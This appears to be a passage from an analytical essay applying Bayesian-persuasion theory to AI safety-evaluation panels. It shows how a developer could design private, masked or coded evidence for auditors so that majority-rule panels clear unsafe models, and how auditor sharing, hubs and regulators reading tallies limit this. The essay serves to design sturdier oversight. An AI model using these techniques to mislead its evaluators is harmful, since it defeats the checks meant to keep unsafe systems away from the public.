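An auditor sees two passes for the 100 safe models whose only fail is in the report it doesn't see, and for the 100 unsafe models with three passes. It sees a pass in its own report and a fail in its colleague's for another 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, and the reverse for 100 more of each. In all three cases it is 50 percent confident that the model is safe, so it approves. The panel clears 700 of the 900 models, or 7/9, which is less than the 5/6 achieved with coded messages but more than 2/3.

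Here a single pass is evidence of safety on its own, because safe models pass any given test two times in three and unsafe models only one time in three. A rule requiring every document to be informative on its own would therefore rule out masking but would not bring the developer back to 2/3. The developer would still have to coordinate the results closely and accept that every safe model fails one of its tests.

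The scheme depends on each auditor not reading one of the three reports. Anyone who read all three could tell whether each model was safe, because only safe models get exactly two passes. If the developer had to give all three reports to even one auditor, that auditor would dominate the other two, and no policy, coded or readable, could get the developer more than 2/3.

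## Does more sharing among auditors always weaken the developer?

No, sharing more can also help the developer. Suppose links are added one at a time among three auditors until they form a one-way ring. The first link creates a dominating pair and lowers the developer's value from 5/6 to 2/3, and the second leaves it unchanged. The third closes the ring and raises the value back to 5/6, even though it gives one auditor more evidence.

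That case depends on one-way access and masked messages. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman and colleagues) shows that extra links can also help the developer when sharing is mutual, sometimes even when it sends only favourable and unfavourable messages. In their model, auditors' messages reach only their direct neighbours, the quota is at least half the panel, and the developer knows the network and designs its policy to fit.

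On any network, the developer's value lies between the public and private values. It drops to the public value if all the auditors are linked to one another, so auditors who could share freely would do best to share everything. The effect of partial sharing is harder to predict.

### Nine auditors

The main example in Kerman and colleagues' paper has nine receivers (here, auditors), a quota of five and a prior of 1/3. Suppose there are 900 models, 300 of them safe. As before, the developer can get each auditor to wrongly approve at most as many unsafe models as there are safe ones. That limit is 300 per auditor, or 2,700 wrongful approvals across all nine.

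| Who shares | Links | Unsafe models cleared, out of 600 | Developer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 540 | 14/15 |
| Four pairs, with one auditor alone | 4 | 500 | 8/9 |
| Each auditor with two neighbours, in a circle | 9 | 540 | 14/15 |
| Everyone with everyone | 36 | 300 | 2/3 |

With no sharing, the developer uses exactly five wrongful approvals for each unsafe model it gets cleared, so 2,700 are enough for 540 models.

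Pairs make this harder because two auditors who read the same messages end up with the same belief. Each pair votes as a bloc, so the panel behaves like five voters with weights of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The only way to get exactly five approvals is to persuade two pairs and the auditor who works alone, and the developer can mislead that auditor about only 300 models. After that, it has 1,200 wrongful approvals left and must persuade three pairs to clear each model, which uses six approvals, one more than required. It clears 200 more models, for a total of 500.

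Five more links turn the four pairs and the lone auditor into a circle. Former partners no longer read the same messages, because each now has a second neighbour whom the other can't see. *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion* (Kerman and Tenev, 2024) gives a simple policy for this network. The developer sends everyone a favourable message about each safe model. For 540 of the unsafe models, it sends unfavourable messages to two neighbouring auditors, picked at random, and favourable ones to the other seven. The two neighbours reject the model, and so do the auditors on either side of them, who each see one of the unfavourable messages. The other five auditors see three favourable messages each and approve.

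The two unfavourable messages can fall in nine places in the circle, and each auditor approves in five of them. Each auditor therefore wrongly approves 300 unsafe models, the most it will tolerate. For the last 60 unsafe models, every auditor gets an unfavourable message. The panel now has more than twice as many links as it had with pairs, and it clears 40 more unsafe models.

Babichenko and colleagues show that in any network with mutual links, the developer can reach its private value if any two linked auditors each have another contact whom the other lacks. A circle of four or more auditors meets this condition. Some onward sharing need not weaken the developer. If messages travelled two or three steps around the circle of nine, each auditor would see five or seven of them, but no two auditors would see the same set. The developer could then get 14/15 with masked messages. At four steps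 every auditor would see every message, and the value would fall to 2/3.

### Auditors who see everything

Suppose instead that one of the nine auditors swaps messages with each of the other eight, who share nothing with one another. This auditor is a *hub*, and it dominates the others.

The argument for a dominating pair shows that the hub and any one colleague can wrongly approve at most 300 different unsafe models between them. Each unsafe model that the hub approves therefore uses up one of every colleague's 300 possible wrongful approvals, whether or not that colleague approves it. Misleading the hub about a model uses up nine wrongful approvals, whereas misleading five colleagues uses up only five. The developer does best to mislead only the eight colleagues. They can give 2,400 wrongful approvals in total, enough to get 480 unsafe models approved, so the developer's value is 13/15.

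Under this policy the hub sees every unfavourable message, so it is right about all 900 models, but other auditors outvote it five to four on 480 of them.

A panel of nine with a hub can give the developer at most 13/15, whatever other links it has. The same limit applies if everyone reads one auditor's message and that auditor reads nobody else's. Kerman and colleagues compare such an auditor to a social media influencer and note that this arrangement also keeps the sender below the private value.

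More hubs lower the limit further. Kerman and Tenev show in their 2022 paper that the developer has to ignore every hub, so *m* hubs leave it with *n* − *m* auditors to persuade:

$$\text{value with } m \text{ hubs} = p\times\frac{(n-m)+k}{k}$$

This holds until the developer's value falls to the public value. For the panel of nine, the value is 4/5 with two hubs, 11/15 with three, and 2/3, the public value, with four. Once four auditors read everything, more sharing among the other five can't lower it further.

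A single hub has only eight links, one fewer than the circle, but limits the developer more. The position of the links matters more than their number. *Persuasion on Networks* (Egorov and Sonin, 2020) also finds that the sender may do better to target people at the edge of the network than those at its centre. Its model is different, in that people can either pay for direct access to the sender's message or rely on their contacts for it.

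### How a single link can help the developer

Another of Kerman and colleagues' examples has eight auditors, a quota of four and, again, a prior of 1/3. Auditor 4 swaps messages with auditors 1, 2, 3 and 5, and auditor 6 swaps messages with auditors 7 and 8. Auditor 4 is a hub within a group of five, which is larger than the quota, so the developer gains nothing by trying to mislead auditor 4. That leaves seven auditors, and the developer's value is at most 11/12.

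Now auditors 5 and 6 start sharing too. The developer can then get every model cleared, using the following policy for 900 models.

| Models | Who gets an unfavourable message | Who rejects | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 safe | Nobody | Nobody | All eight |
| 300 unsafe | Auditor 6 | Auditors 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Auditors 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 300 unsafe | Auditors 1, 2 and 3 | Auditors 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Auditors 5, 6, 7 and 8 |

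Each auditor approves 300 safe and 300 unsafe models, so it is exactly 50 percent confident that a model is safe when it approves it. The new link lets the developer split the panel into two teams of four and mislead one team at a time. Without the link, any bad news sent to auditor 5 also reaches auditor 4, who then rejects as well, leaving only three approvals. With the link, auditor 5 gets the bad news from auditor 6, whose messages auditor 4 can't see.

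Kerman and Tenev's 2022 paper includes a version with two hubs in the group of five, where adding one link raises the developer's value from at most 5/6 to 1.

The new link looks like good practice from the outside, because it gives two groups of auditors who had worked separately a point of contact. Kerman and colleagues observe that a sender facing a well-informed hub can either try to cut the hub's ties or encourage more communication elsewhere. Here, encouraging communication works just as well as cutting ties and looks far more benign.

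They also prove that whenever added links help the sender in this way, the receivers' collective decision is wrong more often. The panel clears safe models with or without the links, so the developer gains only by getting more unsafe ones cleared. In the example with nine auditors, the panel misjudges 500 of the 900 models when eight auditors work in pairs, 540 when those eight form a circle, and 300 when everyone shares results.

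### Hierarchies, separate groups and harmless links

Kerman and colleagues extend the result to several families of networks. In most of the proofs, they first show that domination keeps the sender below the private value, then add links until nobody dominates anybody else.

A *stellar* network is a hierarchy in which one member sees the messages of everyone in the group, and the rest form separate subgroups with the same structure, down to individuals. If such a group is larger than the quota, and at least as many auditors are outside it as it has levels below the top, adding some set of links raises the developer's value to its private value. For example, a lead auditor might swap messages with three colleagues while a fifth auditor works alone. With a quota of three and a prior of 1/3, the developer's value is 7/9. If the fifth auditor starts sharing with the three colleagues but not with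 the lead, the value rises to 8/9.

A *galaxy* consists of separate groups, each with its own hub. The result applies if each group has at least three members, fewer members than the quota, and no more than half the panel, and if no combination of groups adds up to exactly the quota. In a *cluster* network, all members of a group share with each other. Two groups of three with a quota of four fit both descriptions. Each group votes as a bloc and the developer needs both, so the developer's value is 2/3. If each auditor also swaps messages with one counterpart in the other group, the value rises to 5/6.

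The cluster result has an exception that the 2025 paper misses. With three pairs and a quota of four, any two pairs supply exactly four approvals. The developer can mislead two pairs at a time, just as it misleads two auditors out of three in the running example, and get a value of 5/6. That is already the private value for six auditors and a quota of four, so extra links can't raise it. A rule in Kerman and Tenev's 2022 paper covers this case. Sharing within groups of equal size does not lower the sender's value if the ratio of groups to groups needed equals the ratio of receivers to the quota.

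Other links make no difference because the developer can work around them. Suppose four of nine auditors share everything with one another and the other five share nothing. With a quota of five, the developer still gets 14/15. Of the 600 unsafe models, it gets 240 cleared by the five separate auditors and 300 by the group of four plus one of the five, chosen at random. Kerman and Tenev prove that this works whenever there are enough unlinked auditors to meet the quota by themselves.

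*Bayesian Persuasion in Networks* (Kerman, Tenev and Tsodikovich, 2025) studies more generally which networks do not constrain the sender. It considers policies that never try to persuade certain receivers, which effectively splits the network and stops some messages from spreading. It uses these policies to derive minimum values for the sender and conditions under which the sender can do no better.

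In some networks, however, no added link helps the developer. This is true when one auditor already sees every message, because that auditor will still see them all whatever links the others add. It is also true when the panel has an odd number of members, the quota is a bare majority, and all but one member share everything.

### Panels of three to six

AI evaluations are more likely to involve a handful of organisations than dozens. The values below assume a prior of 1/3 and a majority quota. Under "pairs", as many auditors as possible have one partner each.

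| Panel | No sharing | Pairs | One hub | Circle | Everyone shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 auditors, quota 2 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 auditors, quota 3 | 7/9 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 2/3 |
| 5 auditors, quota 3 | 8/9 | 5/6 | 7/9 | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| 6 auditors, quota 4 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 2/3 |

A mutual link can help the developer when there are four or more auditors, but never when there are three. The bloc effect is easy to check in panels this small, using a result from Kerman and Tenev (2024) on voters with unequal weights. They prove that if everyone votes for what they believe, public messages are the sender's best choice exactly when some voter has a veto. With two pairs and a quota of three, each pair has a veto, so the developer gets only 2/3. In the panels of five and six, no pair has a veto, and the developer keeps some or all of its gain.

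The circle is probably less dangerous in these panels than it appears from the table. The policy with plain messages works only if the quota is at least three below the number of auditors, because a single unfavourable message makes three auditors reject. Under majority rule, this requires a panel of at least seven. In a circle of four, five or six, the developer would have to use masked messages, which competent evaluators would probably question. Hierarchies with more than one level below the top also need at least seven auditors for the stellar result to apply.

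More sharing is riskier when the quota is exactly half the auditors, because it can help the developer. Suppose two of four approvals are enough, auditor 2 shares with auditors 1 and 3, and auditor 4 works alone. The developer's value is 5/6. If auditors 3 and 4 start sharing, the value rises to 1, and the developer needs only plain messages. For half of the unsafe models, it sends an unfavourable message only to auditor 4, so auditors 1 and 2 don't see it and approve. For the other half, it sends the unfavourable message only to auditor 1, so auditors 3 and 4 approve.

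The hub is the most dependable safeguard short of full sharing. It reduces the developer's value in all four panels, and no later link among the other auditors can undo that. With three or four auditors, it brings the value all the way down to 2/3.

### Evidence from experiments

No published experiment appears to have tested these predictions on people who can exchange the persuader's messages. *Persuading an audience* (Ziegler, 2023) comes closest, comparing public and private messages in a laboratory game. Pairs of participants, who couldn't talk to each other, decided whether to invest without knowing whether conditions were good or bad. A sender who always wanted them to invest gave each a recommendation.

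Participants followed 78 to 90 percent of the recommendations that the theory predicted they would follow. But private messages did worse than predicted. They should have been more persuasive than public messages in the version of the game where each participant gained more from investing if the other didn't, but the two were equally persuasive. Participants responded less consistently to private messages. They also invested less after private bad advice, though not after public bad advice, and Ziegler suggests that they disliked being treated differently from their partner. If auditors react the same way, the private value overstates what a developer could achieve over repeated audits.

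Other experiments let people share information but have no persuader. In *Why Do Committees Work?*, members shared their private information truthfully before voting, and their committees did better than the theory predicted. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) gave groups with a common goal noisy information that they could share only locally. Groups agreed on the right action less often in larger networks with fewer local connections, where small pockets of people held on to wrong beliefs. Sparse sharing can therefore cause errors even when nobody is trying to mislead the group.

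## What changes if auditors or regulators see the verdicts instead of the evidence?

A verdict is easier to share than the evidence behind it because it reveals few of the developer's secrets. But a panel's verdicts together can reveal more than any one auditor's evidence. Under the private policy that gives the developer 5/6, an auditor who approves is only 50 percent confident that the model is safe, but the three verdicts together show exactly which models are safe. These are the results for 300 models.

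| Verdicts | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 100 | 0 |
| Two approvals, one rejection | 0 | 150 |
| Three rejections | 0 | 50 |

The developer sends all three auditors a favourable message about every safe model, so the auditors never disagree about a safe model. Anyone who knows this policy and sees a two-to-one vote can conclude that the model is unsafe, even though two approvals are enough to clear it.

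### A regulator who reads the tally

Suppose the panel only advises, and a regulator with the same prior and threshold decides after seeing all three verdicts. The regulator clears the 100 models with three approvals and rejects the rest, so the developer's chance of clearance falls from 5/6 to 1/3. If the regulator hears only that a model met the quota, and not the tally, it can still work out that 250 models do so and that 100 of them are safe. It is then 40 percent confident that the model is safe, which is below its threshold, so it rejects all 250.

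The developer would redesign its policy in response, but it now has to persuade only the regulator, whose evidence is the auditors' verdicts. The developer's value is therefore 2/3, as with a single auditor, whatever messages the panel gets. A regulator with a threshold of 0.9 would limit the developer's value to 37 percent, however lenient the auditors were.

The extra 1/6 that the developer gains from private messages therefore depends on a mechanical quota, where someone counts the approvals without interpreting their pattern.

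A split vote isn't always a bad sign, though. Kerman and colleagues describe a different policy for panels whose quota is one short of unanimity. In the running example, the developer sends favourable messages to two auditors, chosen at random, for every safe model and for half of the unsafe ones. Every model the panel clears then has one vote against it, and half of these models are safe. To interpret a split, the regulator has to know the disclosure policy. If it rejected every split, it would in effect raise the quota to three, and the developer could still get 2/3 of its models cleared.

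### An auditor who sees a colleague's verdict

One auditor who reads everything a colleague reads is enough to limit the developer to 2/3. The proof uses that access only to let the auditor work out whether its colleague rejects the model. The auditor can also learn this from the colleague's verdict, so the same limit holds if one auditor sees only another's final verdict before giving its own.

Masked messages, which preserve the developer's 5/6 in the one-way ring, don't get it round this, because it can't encrypt a colleague's verdict.

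The limit also holds for larger panels if the auditors decide one after another and each sees all the earlier verdicts. The auditor whose approval meets the quota has seen every earlier verdict and is still at least 50 percent confident that the model is safe. Among cleared models with the same record of verdicts up to that approval, at least half are therefore safe. This is true for every such record, so at least half of all cleared models are safe. The developer's value is therefore 2/3 for any panel size and quota. For nine auditors and a quota of five, it falls from 14/15 to 2/3.

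The verdicts have to be final. If the auditors show each other provisional verdicts once and then vote, the developer can get back to almost 5/6 with a contrived policy. For a tiny share of models, the policy sends one auditor a special message that leads to a provisional approval. Enough of these models are unsafe that an ordinary favourable message leaves the other auditors' confidence just below 1/2, so all three auditors provisionally reject nearly every model. When they see that nobody has approved, they can rule out the special cases. Their confidence returns to 1/2, and those with favourable messages approve in the final vote.

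The trick fails if the auditors keep exchanging verdicts until another round would tell nobody anything new. By then, each auditor gives the same verdict on all models with the same history of verdicts. If one auditor approves all of these models, at least half of them are safe. If another rejects them all, fewer than half are. Both can't be true, so the panel ends up unanimous and the developer gets at most 2/3. (Robert Aumann proved a related and much better-known result in 1976, that people who share a prior cannot "agree to disagree".)

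### Sincere and strategic auditors

These limits apply to auditors who vote *sincerely*. A sincere auditor wants its own verdict to be right, so it approves whenever it thinks the model is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe. An auditor who votes *strategically* wants the panel's result to be right, so it considers only the cases in which its vote would change that result.

Under the private policy, a strategic auditor should reject because its approval is decisive only when the model is unsafe, an instance of the swing voter's curse. Kerman and colleagues consider an auditor who has received a favourable message and whose colleagues vote sincerely. They calculate that the panel will be right half the time if this auditor approves and always right if it rejects.

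A developer who knows that the auditors are strategic can do far better than 5/6. In *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, Bardhi and Guo (2018) prove that under any quota short of unanimity, the sender can get as close to certain approval as it likes. They illustrate the idea with two voters. With 30,000 models, 10,000 of them safe, a version for three auditors and a quota of two could work as follows.

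| Who gets a recommendation to approve | Safe models | Unsafe models |
|---|---|---|
| All three auditors | 9,700 | 19,670 |
| Two auditors, chosen at random | 300 | 30 |
| One auditor, chosen at random | 0 | 300 |

If the auditors follow these recommendations, the panel clears 29,700 models, or 99 percent. An auditor advised to approve is only 33 percent confident that the model is safe, about the same as before the audit. But its vote is decisive for just 220 models, and 200 of those are safe, so approving is the better choice. An auditor advised to reject has a decisive vote only on unsafe models, so it follows its recommendation too.

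In the equilibrium that Kerman and colleagues set aside as unappealing, everyone approves because no single vote can change the outcome. Bardhi and Guo's policy is harder to dismiss, because each voter is sometimes decisive and strictly prefers to follow the sender's recommendation. A regulator who read the tally would still not be misled, because here a unanimous approval means that the model is probably unsafe, while a two-to-one split means that it is 91 percent likely to be safe.

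That reversal is also a reason to doubt that a developer could carry out the scheme with real tests. In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) assume that more favourable messages never make the good state less likely. They say one would expect this if each voter sees a selection of simple independent experiments. In the running example, this assumption brings the developer back to 2/3 when auditors are strategic. At least half of the models with exactly two approvals must be safe, or some auditor would refuse to cast the deciding vote. The safe share among models with three approvals must be at least as high as among those approved by any one pair of auditors. The developer can still gain from private messages if the auditors have different thresholds. It sends favourable messages to overlapping combinations of auditors, each large enough to meet the quota, and no auditor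 can tell which combination its message belongs to.

Auditors are also harder to persuade if they personally lose something by approving. In the example with 30,000 models, an auditor's approval so rarely changes the decision that the expected benefit of approving is only 0.6 percent of the value of a correct decision. An auditor who risked even slightly more than that in reputation would reject. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies voters who each bear a personal loss for supporting the sender. Private messages still work better for the sender than public ones, and the voters who lose least by supporting the sender are the most likely to support it when it is wrong. But the sender can't be certain of winning unless at least one voter would have supported it without any persuasion if that voter were deciding alone.

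Being in a large group doesn't necessarily protect strategic voters from persuasion, even when they have information of their own. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2025) shows that in a large election decided by majority rule, a persuader who adds to what voters already know can bring about any outcome in some equilibrium.

### Why unanimity makes verdicts redundant

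Letting the auditors see each other's verdicts makes no difference with a quota of three. Bardhi and Guo prove that when every voter must agree, the sender does equally well using private messages, using public messages, or approaching the voters one at a time in any order, with each seeing the earlier decisions. A voter's approval counts only if all the others approve, so a strategic voter already reasons as though it had seen them do so.

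If approval must be unanimous and all the voters care about the same fact, the developer does exactly as well as if it faced only the strictest voter. With thresholds of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the developer's value is therefore 37 percent.

Bardhi and Guo focus mainly on voters who care about different but related aspects of a project, such as regulators with separate areas of responsibility. An AI panel with one evaluator for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons would be similar. If each voter gets evidence only about its own area and approval must be unanimous, the sender may do best to tell the strictest voter the whole truth. More lenient voters are then willing to approve with little or no evidence, because they know their vote counts only if the strict voter is satisfied. Restricting evidence this way also protects panels without a unanimity rule. The sender can no longer be certain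 of approval, and every voter is strictly better off than when each voter's evidence can depend on all areas.

### When later auditors follow earlier ones

Now suppose each auditor has honest, independent evidence instead of a message from a coordinated policy. Each runs a test that passes 80 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones. The auditors decide in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them.

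The first auditor starts with a prior of 1/3. A pass raises its confidence to 67 percent and a fail lowers it to 11 percent, so its verdict reveals its test result. If the first auditor rejects, the second starts from 11 percent. Even a pass would raise that only to 33 percent, so the second auditor rejects whatever its own test shows. The third auditor therefore learns nothing from the second verdict and is in the same position as the second auditor was. Economists call this an *information cascade*. It begins once the earlier verdicts outweigh any single result, and from then on no new evidence affects the outcome.

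In this example, a rejection by the first auditor starts a cascade of rejections, while a cascade of approvals takes two approvals in a row. If the first auditor approves and the second rejects, their results cancel out, and the third starts again from a 1/3 probability that the model is safe. The table below compares the sequence with a panel that pools its evidence, for 3,000 models, 1,000 of them safe.

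| How the three auditors decide | Safe models cleared | Unsafe models cleared | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share all test results | 896 | 208 | 89.6% |
| Each votes without seeing the others' verdicts | 896 | 208 | 89.6% |
| In sequence, seeing earlier verdicts | 768 | 144 | 87.5% |

In the sequence, 200 safe models fail the first test and are never cleared. The panel also clears fewer unsafe models, because cascades of rejections start more easily, but it makes more mistakes overall.

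Adding more auditors would hardly improve accuracy. However long the sequence, the auditors eventually settle on rejecting about 24 percent of safe models and approving about 5 percent of unsafe ones, and they are right 89 percent of the time. If a hundred auditors pooled their test results instead, they would almost never be wrong.

An outsider can also misread a cascade. Suppose the first five auditors all approve. Only the first two approvals contain information, so the model is 89 percent likely to be safe. Someone who treated all five as independent would put the figure at 99.8 percent. Eyster and Rabin, in *Rational and Naive Herding*, study people who make this mistake. They give the earliest decisions too much weight and become fully confident even when they are wrong, so watching others can leave them worse off on average.

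A regulator can reduce wrong cascades by withholding some evidence. In *The Positive Effect of Garbling on Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and Hann-Caruthers show that a schedule fixed in advance can do this by giving most auditors in the sequence a little information and occasionally giving one a fuller result. Suppose the prior is 50 percent and a test moves an auditor's belief to 80 percent after a pass and 33 percent after a fail. The standard guarantee is that the sequence settles on the right verdict at least 71 percent of the time, and the schedule can raise this to almost 89 percent. For some other kinds of evidence, withholding doesn't help.

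### A developer who designs evidence for the whole sequence

*Herd Design* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) studies a sender who chooses the evidence in such a sequence and cares about the action people eventually settle on. The sender picks one kind of test for everyone, and each person gets an independent result. The paper gives the exact conditions under which the sender does as well as it would if nobody could see anyone else's action.

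The one-auditor policy performs badly for the developer here. It passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. If each auditor got its own result from such a test, an unsafe model would eventually fail one. That auditor would know the model was unsafe and reject it, and every later auditor would reject it too. In the long run, auditors would approve only the safe models, which are 1/3 of the total.

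With just two verdicts, approve and reject, the developer can still design a test that brings its long-run chance of approval as close to 2/3 as it likes. For this to work, the auditors have to settle on approval when their shared belief that the model is safe is barely above 1/2, so about half of the models approved this way are unsafe. Even the worst result must be very weak evidence against the model, because otherwise an auditor who got it would reject and break the run of approvals. Strongly favourable results must be rare and only just strong enough to persuade an auditor to approve. In a typical successful case, the first several auditors reject, and each rejection slightly lowers the shared belief. Then one auditor gets a result good enough to approve, the shared belief jumps to just over 1/2, and almost every later auditor approves.

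The conditions matter when there are more than two verdicts. For example, if "approve with conditions" covers too wide a range of beliefs, the auditors can get stuck on it before they reach the verdict the developer wants. Arieli and colleagues also describe overshooting, where evidence strong enough to move the auditors to one of the developer's target beliefs carries them past another.

In *Persuading crowds*, Lorecchio considers a sender who can change its evidence over time and whose audience also has private information. Depending on the circumstances, the sender may prefer to let people learn from one another or to start a herd immediately.

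When a developer controls all the evidence, sincere auditors who see earlier final verdicts are as well protected as auditors who share everything, since both arrangements limit the developer to 2/3. But when auditors have sound evidence of their own, showing them earlier verdicts can spread an early error that shared evidence would have corrected. A panel can avoid this by having its members submit sealed verdicts to a regulator, who then reads the full tally. If each auditor's evidence is a single pass or fail, the regulator learns as much from the tally as from the test reports. If the evidence is more detailed, the regulator learns less from the tally, because it counts both a narrow pass and an overwhelming one as an approval.

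## What if the developer does not know who talks to whom?

A developer does much worse when auditors share evidence unexpectedly than when it expects them to share. Suppose it uses the private policy that clears five models in six, and the auditors then compare messages. The developer sends unfavourable messages only about unsafe models, so any auditor who sees one rejects the model. These are the results for 300 models, 100 of them safe.

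| What the auditors do | Unsafe models cleared, out of 200 | Probability of clearance | How often the panel decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 150 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Auditor 1 reads auditor 2's message | 100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Auditors 1 and 2 swap messages | 50 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| All three share | 0 | 1/3 | always |
| All three share, and the developer expected it | 100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

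When all three auditors share their messages, the panel clears only the safe models, as it would under full disclosure. Every unsafe model comes with at least one unfavourable message, and now all three auditors read it. If the developer had known they would share, it would have sent them all the same evidence and kept its 2/3.

### When the private policy is worth the risk

Let *s* be the probability that all three auditors share everything. Otherwise nobody shares. The developer knows *s* but has to choose its policy before it finds out which will happen, and the auditors' decision to share doesn't depend on what the messages say. The private policy then gives the developer

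$$(1-s)\times\frac56+s\times\frac13=\frac56-\frac{s}{2}$$

The public policy gives 2/3 either way, so the developer should switch to it once *s* exceeds 1/3.

That threshold is the same for stricter auditors, and it doesn't depend on the prior as long as the private value is below 1. With *n* auditors and a quota of *k*, the private policy clears *n*/*k* times as many unsafe models as the public one if nobody shares, and none if everyone does. The two policies are equally good when *s* is 1 − *k*/*n*, which is 4/9 for five approvals out of nine. If the only risk is that one pair among three auditors will swap messages, the private policy does better than the public one as long as the probability of a swap is below 1/2.

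With three identical auditors, no compromise between the two policies beats both. Suppose *s* = 1/3, so that sharing is half as likely as no sharing. Each model scores two points if the panel would clear it without sharing and one more if the panel would clear it with sharing. Both policies score 600. The 100 safe models can score at most 300 in total. The unsafe models have the same limit, because each point normally uses up one of the 300 wrongful approvals that the auditors will tolerate. Unsafe models can score an extra point each only if at least as many safe models come with the same three messages and miss an approval, which lowers the limit on wrongful approvals by at least the number of extra points. For other values of *s*, the same conclusion follows from this bound of 600 and the ceilings of 5/6 without sharing and 2/3 with it.

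Compromises can work in larger panels if the developer has some idea where the leak will be. Suppose it suspects that one particular auditor out of nine might swap messages with all the others. With a quota of five, the fully private policy gives 14/15 if this doesn't happen and 1/3 if it does. The developer could instead send that auditor the same message about every model and mislead only the other eight. This gives 13/15 in both cases, so it is better when the probability of a swap exceeds 1/9.

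Haghtalab and colleagues study this kind of precaution in general. In one of their examples, a seller sends private advertisements to three buyers, one of whom is extremely sceptical. When the product is bad, the seller's expected payoff is about 0.9 if the messages stay private, but about 0.002 if the sceptic's message leaks to the others. The seller can protect itself by sometimes sending discouraging messages about good products too, so that a leaked one no longer proves the product is bad. That raises the payoff to about 0.22, whichever single message leaks. If the leak comes from a buyer chosen at random, the seller does better to give up on persuading the sceptic, which preserves about two-thirds of the payoff it would get if the messages stayed private.

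In the panel of three, the first kind of protection makes the developer lose everything it gains from privacy, because any single leak creates a dominating pair.

### Networks that the sender knows only in part

In Kerman and colleagues' model, the sender knows the network and designs its policy around it. Three other models relax this assumption in different ways. None of the three has a quota, so they are more relevant to how sharing changes individual auditors' verdicts than to how a developer assembles a majority.

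*Persuasion in Networks* (Liporace, 2021) models receivers who see their neighbours' messages and a sender who knows only how many links people have within and between two groups, believers and sceptics. The sender can treat the groups differently but can't target individuals. Believers would do what the sender wants without any evidence, so the sender wants to persuade the sceptics without putting off the believers.

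One of Liporace's examples translates easily into an audit. Two auditors start out 2/3 confident that a model is safe and two start out 1/3 confident, while the developer's own estimate is 1/2. Each auditor approves the model if at least 1/2 confident that it is safe. The developer gives each sceptic a test result, which is equally likely to be a pass or a fail whether or not the model is safe. The sceptics see each other's results, and each believer sees one sceptic's result. If the model is safe, the two results always match. If it is unsafe, they match half the time. A believer learns nothing from a single result and approves. A sceptic who sees two matching results becomes 1/2 confident and approves, even if both are fails. On average 7/8 of the auditors approve, as many as with fully private messages and more than the 3/4 that public evidence would achieve.

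This works because the sceptics see more of each other's messages than the believers do. Liporace proves that if everyone starts from the same belief, exploiting the network never beats a public message. This is consistent with the 5/6 in the running example because Liporace's sender values each approval separately, so it gains nothing from spreading wrongful approvals across different majorities.

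Zhang (2024), in *Persuasion in Networks*, a separate paper with the same main title, considers a very large random network. The sender designs its message before the network forms and delivers it to a small number of people, who pass it on only if it persuades them. Someone who hears nothing can't tell whether the sender stayed silent or the message failed to arrive, so silence is weaker evidence against the sender than it would be if the message were public. The sender can therefore send good news more often without losing the believers, but the news reaches fewer people. Zhang finds that the smaller reach outweighs the gain for a sender who cares only about the average number of people persuaded, unless sceptics are sufficiently better connected than believers. A sender who dislikes risk may still accept the smaller reach, because the outcome varies less.

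In a small panel, silence can hurt the developer instead. Suppose the developer uses the private policy, and auditor 2 has the chance to share its message with auditor 1 half the time, but does so only when the message is favourable. If auditor 1 has a favourable message and hears nothing, its confidence falls from 50 to 40 percent, because silence is more likely when auditor 2 has bad news, and it rejects the model. The panel then clears 175 of the 300 models, fewer than the 200 it would clear if auditor 1 always read auditor 2's message. The private policy leaves an auditor with a favourable message exactly at the approval threshold, so even a small chance that a colleague would have shared good news is enough for silence to change the verdict.

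*Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (Sonin, 2025) develops results from an earlier paper by Egorov and Sonin, which Sonin now describes as defunct. Citizens again either pay for the message, which here comes from a government, or rely on their neighbours to pass it on. The government knows the network, but each link transmits the message only with some probability. Everyone who hears the message hears the same thing, so comparing messages can't reveal inconsistencies. The network still limits the government, because people who can rely on a neighbour won't pay for the message unless it is informative enough to be worth the cost.

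Suppose two auditors have a prior of 1/3, and reading the developer's evidence takes each of them effort worth 1/30 of a correct verdict. If they never talk, the developer can get an average of 1.27 approvals per model. As talking becomes more likely, the developer has to make the evidence more informative to keep both of them reading, and the average falls to about 1.09 when the chance that they talk is 72 percent. Beyond that point, the developer does better to have one auditor read the evidence and tell the other, and the average climbs back to 1.27 when they always talk. Sonin finds the same pattern in larger groups, with persuasion strongest when information almost never passes between people or almost always does.

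With three auditors and a quota of two, the developer's value falls steadily from 5/6 to 2/3 as *s* rises, then stays at 2/3. Occasional sharing therefore has no such special effect.

### Why an auditor might keep quiet

So far, auditors have seen each other's evidence automatically or by chance. Real auditors decide whether to share it. Under the private policy, this decision matters most for an auditor with an unfavourable message, because the other two auditors may be about to clear an unsafe model.

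In *Organized Information Transmission*, Taneva and Mathevet (2022) describe a "single-meeting scheme", in which the sender invites some of the receivers to one meeting and tells the others nothing. They prove that the best such scheme is optimal for the sender if each receiver has two options, approving never becomes less attractive when others approve, and the sender never loses from an extra approval. The running example meets these conditions, so the developer can get its 5/6 without sending any favourable messages. When a model is safe, the developer calls no meeting. When a model is unsafe, it usually tells one auditor, chosen at random, and otherwise tells all three. An auditor who hears nothing is 50 percent confident that the model is safe, and approves. The scheme works only if the informed auditor does not warn the others.

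An auditor that cares only about getting its own verdict right has no reason to warn the other auditors, since it will be right anyway. One that cares about the panel's decision would warn them unless it had something to lose. Confidentiality terms might forbid it to share, or it might fear losing access to the developer's next model. It might also want to be the only evaluator that caught the problem.

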